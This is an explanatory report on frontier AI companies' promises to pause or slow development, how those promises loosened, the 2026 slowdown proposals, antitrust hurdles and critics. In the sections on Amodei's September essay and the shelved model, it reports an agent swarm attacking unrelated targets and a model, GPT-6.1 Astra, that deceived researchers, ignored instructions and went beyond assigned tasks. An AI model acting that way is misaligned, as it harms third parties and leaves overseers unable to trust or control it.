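Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project once he learned that Germany had no bomb. People who build AI out of fear should also be able to name a discovery that would make them stop. Beginning in 2018, some of them publicly said what would make them stop, but most of those promises have since changed.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The Charter said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

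A builder who fears only that someone worse will win should be willing to make this promise. But it applies only when the leader is careful. OpenAI may keep racing a careless leader, and the promise doesn't require it to stop if AGI turns out to be far more dangerous than anyone thought. OpenAI would also judge whether a rival was safe enough to deserve its help, and companies tend to think they are safer than their rivals.

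OpenAI repeated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but it has never announced that a rival met the condition. Its board did discuss a merger with Anthropic in November 2023, but that was after the board had fired Sam Altman and needed new leaders. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new statement of principles no longer included the promise. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody had the ring. This is a coherent reason to drop the promise, because helping one project finish first would give that project the power Altman was worried about. The timing was also convenient, since by September a company known for safety was winning the race. The Charter stayed on OpenAI's website, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI considers the promise withdrawn.

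### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set a condition for pausing that didn't depend on rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organization, explains that the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic itself would judge whether the condition was met, with the help of an officer it appointed.

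The first version of Anthropic's policy already had an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024 the exception had widened to allow Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft of a model by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The policy led Anthropic to give the model stronger safeguards than earlier ones, but Anthropic never announced a pause under it.

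On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked and adding transparency and accountability. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

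Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) describes the pledge's replacement as a more flexible "Frontier Safety Roadmap" that lets the company decide whether to continue. Anthropic kept one conditional promise, which TIME reported as a commitment to delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and Anthropic kept an appendix of that name through four more revisions by July.

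By autumn Anthropic was arguably leading, which is one half of the condition. The other half depends on what its leaders count as significant risk. METR had agreed with them that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Formally it didn't, because the policy had always provided for regular updates. But the people who took the commitments seriously in 2023 did so because they expected them to hold when pausing became expensive.

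### Karnofsky's conditions

Holden Karnofsky gave his own conditions in October 2023, before he joined Anthropic, in an essay called *We're Not Ready*. One of its headings began, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". He meant a worldwide pause, backed by regulation, on new hardware and better algorithms as well as larger training runs. The pause would end when people understood how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resume before they went beyond that point. He thought this might take decades. He was much less sure about a partial pause, such as one in a single country.

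Karnofsky already thought AI dangerous enough to justify stopping. He was waiting for other people to agree, so further evidence of danger would meet his condition only if it persuaded them. This fits his later argument, in defense of Anthropic, that most of its competitors don't want to slow down.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He didn't say what evidence would change his mind.

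| Condition | Trigger | Who judges | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A safer project is close to AGI | OpenAI | Never invoked; absent from the 2026 principles |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Its models outgrow its safeguards | Anthropic | Removed in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Anthropic leads, and catastrophic risk is significant | Anthropic's leaders | Not invoked |
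| Karnofsky, 2023 | The world agrees to an enforced pause | In effect, governments | Not met |
| Amodei, 2026 | Anthropic stops believing that safe AI is possible | Anthropic | Not met |

### Calls to slow down in 2026

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June, a little over three months after dropping its own promise, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of its internal code. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the following week Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks including loss of control and automated AI research.

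On 28 July, employees of the frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signers wanted the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers that day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The next day, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200.

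The signers asked for the means to slow down if it became necessary, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. This made the letter easy to sign, even for executives. OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which said AI might at some point speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it.

Three weeks later, OpenAI slowed some of its work, as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited its agents' attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. By 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Axios had published Curi, Mills and Fried's *OpenAI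 is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), Altman told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) noted that rivals might find it hard to agree. That week, OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription.

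### Amodei's September essay and the responses

Amodei had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Amodei compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, he gave two reasons for changing his mind:

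- AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.
- In the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. He thought an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused catastrophic damage, and that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

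Today's models also give researchers something to study. He wrote that if slowing down gained researchers even a year or two before AI became critically capable, and they used the time for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps short of a halt. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

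*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed within hours, but Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, dissented. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Altman accepted that the shift toward safety would have drawbacks, but thought it worthwhile to keep people confident that American companies were acting responsibly.

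Parekh also writes that Washington called the whole thing a hoax. Yet at the end of September the White House got AI companies to sign its Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These measures may make the companies safer but don't directly slow them down.

### The shelved model

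On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

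OpenAI's decision not to release the model is the clearest case so far of a frontier company giving up a finished product because of alignment failures. The company kept developing new models, though, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision delayed its next flagship by a few weeks.

### The November proposals

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, set out a five-part law that he wants Congress to pass for companies at or near the frontier. Two parts would directly limit the speed of development. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. The government could also block the training, internal use or sale of a model that reached certain capabilities without matching gains in safety and security.

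Anthropic has voluntarily begun to do some of this. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making models more capable, though safety researchers may use it immediately. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company has postponed pretraining by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay. Parekh reports that Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

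The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has estimated how much time each step would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives medians with wide uncertainty and assumes the waiting periods apply throughout the period of fastest progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
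|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait at Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared safety standards. They wrote that keeping people in control was the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Limiting AI's capability is a considerable change from 2015, when OpenAI's founders hoped to spread AI widely.

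### Would one company's pause only change who leads?

Anthropic dropped its promise on the grounds that stopping would let others overtake it without making the world safer. Amodei's figures make this plausible. He says the American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months.

A pause by the leading company would delay the frontier even if its rivals kept going. Suppose company A would reach a dangerous capability in month 12 and company B in month 15. If A pauses for two months, it still gets there first, in month 14, so the delay is two months. If A pauses for six months, B gets there first, in month 15, so the delay is three months. As long as B doesn't change its pace, the delay is the length of the pause or of A's lead, whichever is shorter. The extra time is worth having if B is about as careful as A, but may not be if B is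 reckless.

A pause might also change what B does. A company that gives up billions of dollars in sales is more believable than one that only declares its fears. In the stag hunt described earlier, with a 20% chance of catastrophe, a rival does better by holding back once it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that you will hold back too. A costly pause could raise a doubtful rival's estimate above that level. Lifland wants the United States to pause partly to "signal seriousness to China".

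A pause works as a signal to a rival only if the side pausing gives up something it wants and the rival understands why. President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons met neither condition, since the United States gave up little that it wanted and Soviet officials didn't believe it. A rival could also attribute an AI company's pause to technical trouble or a shortage of chips. Anthropic's November delay seems to have done little harm to its standing with investors. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85, though share prices move for many reasons.

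No frontier company has tried a long pause while its competitors continued, so the evidence is indirect. Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's caution didn't prevent a race, but the company stayed at the frontier and was in the lead within four years. OpenAI also stayed near the frontier after its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. When that model's successor came out, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the successor second, behind only Anthropic's best model. Companies can evidently delay for weeks or a few months and remain competitive. Whether one could recover from a year-long pause is unknown, and recovery would be harder if recursive self-improvement made leads grow.

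### Antitrust law

Altman said he was open to slowing down alongside other labs, and Amodei wanted companies to slow down together. But they could not simply sign an agreement, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts usually treat a bare agreement to limit output as illegal whatever the reason, and a promise by three companies to delay their next models could closely resemble such an agreement.

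Antitrust law may forbid AI companies from agreeing to slow down, even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". Six days after his essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claimed that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for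 one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published answers from antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The experts' caution is reasonable, because companies that are allowed to agree to build more slowly could find it easy to agree on other things, such as prices. But each company may legally slow down on its own. Companies may also jointly lobby for a law that slows all of them, since the courts protect this as a form of petitioning the government, and they can ask the Department of Justice whether it would object to a planned agreement. So although antitrust law is a good reason to avoid a private deal, it is a poor reason to wait for others to act first.

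### The critics

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold its shares, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the promise it dropped in February. Within a week the center counted more than 1,000 signers, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

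Some of the signers were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead. A company in a prisoner's dilemma can also race while sincerely asking for a law to stop the race, which weakens the charge of inconsistency. Anthropic's dropped promise is harder to defend, because it concerned only the company's own conduct.

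Other critics think Amodei's plan doesn't go nearly far enough. In September, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared the AI race to driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometers an hour. He thought the driver ought to stop, but Amodei seemed to be proposing to slow to 50. After seeing the 14-day waiting period, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that once Claude was improving itself, it would need six more generations to become dangerously capable. The waiting periods would then add up to 84 days.

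Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in one country can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. Even this critic would let fear of China end the pause, but only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. He would then restart research as slowly as possible without losing.

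A third group suspects that the rules would serve Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks repeated his charge of "regulatory capture" against the November plan. Karpf agrees that the proposals benefit Anthropic, but while Sacks objects to the regulation, Karpf wants tougher regulation that the industry doesn't write. He cites Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. He also predicts that Anthropic will revise its commitments whenever they get in its way. The history of the Responsible Scaling Policy supports that prediction, though the law Amodei wants would make revising those commitments much harder.

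### Why conditions loosen as they come near

It is easy to promise to stop when the danger is years away. In 2023 Anthropic had a small business and could promise to pause without losing much. By 2026 keeping the same promise could have meant losing the lead in a market worth trillions of dollars. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that looked best in advance no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out. This can happen even if the people who made the promise were sincere.

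Anthropic cited its competitors as the reason. A company makes a promise hoping that others will match it or that governments will require it of everyone. If neither happens, the promise puts the company at a disadvantage, and it learns this only after rivals have caught up. Each company that weakens its promise then gives the others a reason to weaken theirs.

Investors add to the pressure not to pause because they invested expecting growth. A long pause would also make it harder for Anthropic to pay for the computing power it has already promised to buy.

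Staff can push a company toward stopping or away from it. More than a thousand signed the July letter, and some of Anthropic's most senior capabilities researchers are moving to safety work. But employees with shares lose money if the company stops, and those who want to build can move to a competitor. The employees most willing to stop may be the first to resign, as Coxon did, which would leave them without a say in the company's decision.

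All these pressures have more influence when the condition for slowing down or stopping is vague. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic admitted that its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it expected. When tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, someone has to decide, and inside a company that person usually has a model almost ready to train or sell. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether Anthropic's models passed one of its early warning thresholds.

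OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can hold itself to a condition when its tests give a clear answer and the delay is a few weeks. When a company has more to lose by waiting, Amodei's proposed law would let the government say no. Lifland expects the government's judgments to be contested too, because the science of measuring these risks is so poor, but he still thinks relying on the government is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.
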